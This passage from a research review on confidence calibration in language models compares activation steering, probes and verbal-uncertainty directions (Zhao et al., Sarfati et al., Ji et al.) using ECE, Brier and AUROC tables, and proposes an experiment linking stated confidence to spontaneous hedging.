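| MMLU, Qwen | Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.188 | 0.263 |
| MMLU, Llama | None | 0.171 | 0.265 |
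| MMLU, Llama | Steering, strength 0.8 | 0.074 | 0.242 |

Llama's ECE of 0.018 on PopQA looks excellent, but a model could achieve it without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If a model with accuracy $a$ always states the same confidence $c$, its scores are

$$\text{ECE}=|a-c|,\qquad \text{Brier}=a(1-a)+(a-c)^2$$

A model with 20% accuracy that always stated 21.8% confidence would have an ECE of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.160, almost exactly Llama's results after the intervention. The scores before the intervention also fit an accuracy of about 20%. At that accuracy, a model that always stated 77% would have an ECE of 0.57 and a Brier score of 0.485, close to the actual 0.495. So replacing the components' activations may have left Llama stating about 20% for nearly every answer. The paper doesn't report AUROC, which would show whether this happened.

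Steering at strength 0.5 is more promising, even though its ECE is higher. If Llama's accuracy is about 20%, giving every answer the same confidence would produce a Brier score of at least 0.16, so a score of 0.146 means the model's confidence still partly distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. The setting with the lowest calibration error is therefore not the most useful for deciding which answers to check.

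The MMLU results were weaker. Llama's best Brier score was only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%, and Qwen's was worse.

The interventions are better evidence about how the models produce their ratings than about how to calibrate them. On Llama's PopQA answers, ordinary Platt scaling, fitted to half the questions, reached an ECE of 0.008 on the other half. Zhao and colleagues say they aren't trying to outperform such methods. Their results show that a few components raise stated confidence, and that weakening this effect doesn't require changing the model's answers.

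### Probes compared with stated confidence

If a probe predicts correctness better than a model's stated confidence, the activations must contain information that the number leaves out. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared the two on forecasts of real events, using a model trained for forecasting (Eternis-Forecaster 8B) and two general models:

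| Model | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC | Probe ECE | Stated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe separated right from wrong forecasts no better than the stated probability did. It was only better calibrated, and that comparison favors the probe because the researchers trained it on graded forecasts but left the stated probabilities uncorrected. Applying Platt scaling to those probabilities might remove most of the difference.

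The AUROC gains in the two GLM models are more interesting because rescaling the stated numbers couldn't produce them. However, the probes had access to the model's reasoning, which sometimes contained the answer or a probability. After Sarfati and colleagues excluded these cases, the gain was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, with a confidence interval of 0.069 to 0.149. For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, and the interval included zero.

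They also tested mathematics problems, where the comparison was fairer because it included recalibrated versions of the other confidence measures. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence, the probe had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for the best alternative, a measure based on token probability. But the model's stated confidence, once recalibrated, had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 versus 0.143).

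Probes can therefore recover information that stated confidence omits, but they don't always, and a lower ECE alone isn't enough to show that they have. Recovering the information also doesn't show whether the model uses it when stating a number. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the prompt and found that the probe's estimate often moved with the stated probability, even when the written reasoning hardly changed. This suggests the model may use the information, but removing an article could affect both signals independently. Changing the activations themselves would test this more directly.

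### Steering hedges in written answers

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, studied doubt expressed in words rather than in requested numbers. They asked models to answer trivia questions and hedge when unsure, and a judge model rated how much doubt each answer expressed. Comparing activations at the last token of the question for the most and least doubtful answers gave them a direction. Adding this direction to the activations made answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made them firmer. A direction found with one set of questions also worked on others.

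They used it to reduce confident errors, meaning wrong answers with little or no hedging. When the model seemed likely to be wrong, they added the direction in proportion to the gap between the semantic entropy of its repeated answers and the doubt it expressed. The table gives averages over three sets of trivia questions, as percentages of all questions. Nearly all the original errors were confident, so the first column counts all of them, confident or not.

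| Model | Errors before | Confident errors after | All errors after | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 | 22.3 | 25.7 | 19.1 | 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 | 29.1 | 35.4 | 7.8 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 34.6 | 43.1 | 16.2 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 | 23.5 | 27.0 | 6.1 | 10.1 |

Confident errors fell in every model, but only partly because of hedging. In Llama-3.1-8B, they fell by 10.1 points. The overall error rate fell by 6.7 points, mainly because the model refused more often, and only 3.4% of the answers were wrong but hedged. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from fewer wrong answers. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, hedging accounted for more than half of the improvement. The share of right answers fell slightly in all four models, for example from 48.5% to 46.4% in Llama-3.1-8B.

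The increase in refusals makes sense because the group of most doubtful answers used to find the direction probably included many refusals. The judge's instructions gave refusals the lowest possible score for decisiveness. The direction may therefore combine hedges such as "I think it's Dodoma" with refusals such as "I don't know". Repeating the search without refusals would show whether the models have a separate direction for hedging.

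Ji and colleagues also tried adding random directions of the same strength. In Llama-3.1-8B, random directions reduced confident errors on TriviaQA from 23.3% to 20.1%, and the chosen direction reduced them to 19.0%, so most of that improvement wasn't specific to verbal doubt. On Natural Questions, random directions reduced confident errors from 40.2% to 35.2%, and the chosen direction reduced them to 26.2%. This is much stronger evidence that the direction itself matters.

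### From requested numbers to spontaneous hedges

The confidence numbers a model gives when asked and the hedges it produces spontaneously may not come from the same signal. Kumaran and colleagues checked that the answers in their main experiment contained no hedges, so their steering direction reflects differences between ratings of plain answers. Ji and colleagues, in contrast, found a direction for doubt before the answer began.

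Word order also matters. In "I think it's Dodoma", the model writes the hedge before the answer, so a signal that forms just after "Dodoma" can't influence it. That signal could influence a hedge at the end, as in "Dodoma, but I'm not sure", or the wording of the next sentence. An opening hedge must depend on something the model has computed from the question, or on a habit of tone.

Hedges and numerical confidence ratings could still have a common source. An unfamiliar question might first make a model more likely to hedge and later lower its rating of the answer. The ratings and hedges would then tend to agree, even if the model produced them through different steps. But if the steps differ, a method that improves the ratings might leave the hedges unchanged. An intervention just before the model writes its rating, like the one Zhao and colleagues used, would probably have this result.

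None of these studies tested this, but researchers could do so by finding both directions in the same model. They would add the stated-confidence direction while the model writes ordinary answers and count the hedges, then add the verbal-doubt direction while the model rates its confidence in a fixed answer and record the rating. If each direction changed both outputs by a similar amount, findings about one would probably apply to the other.
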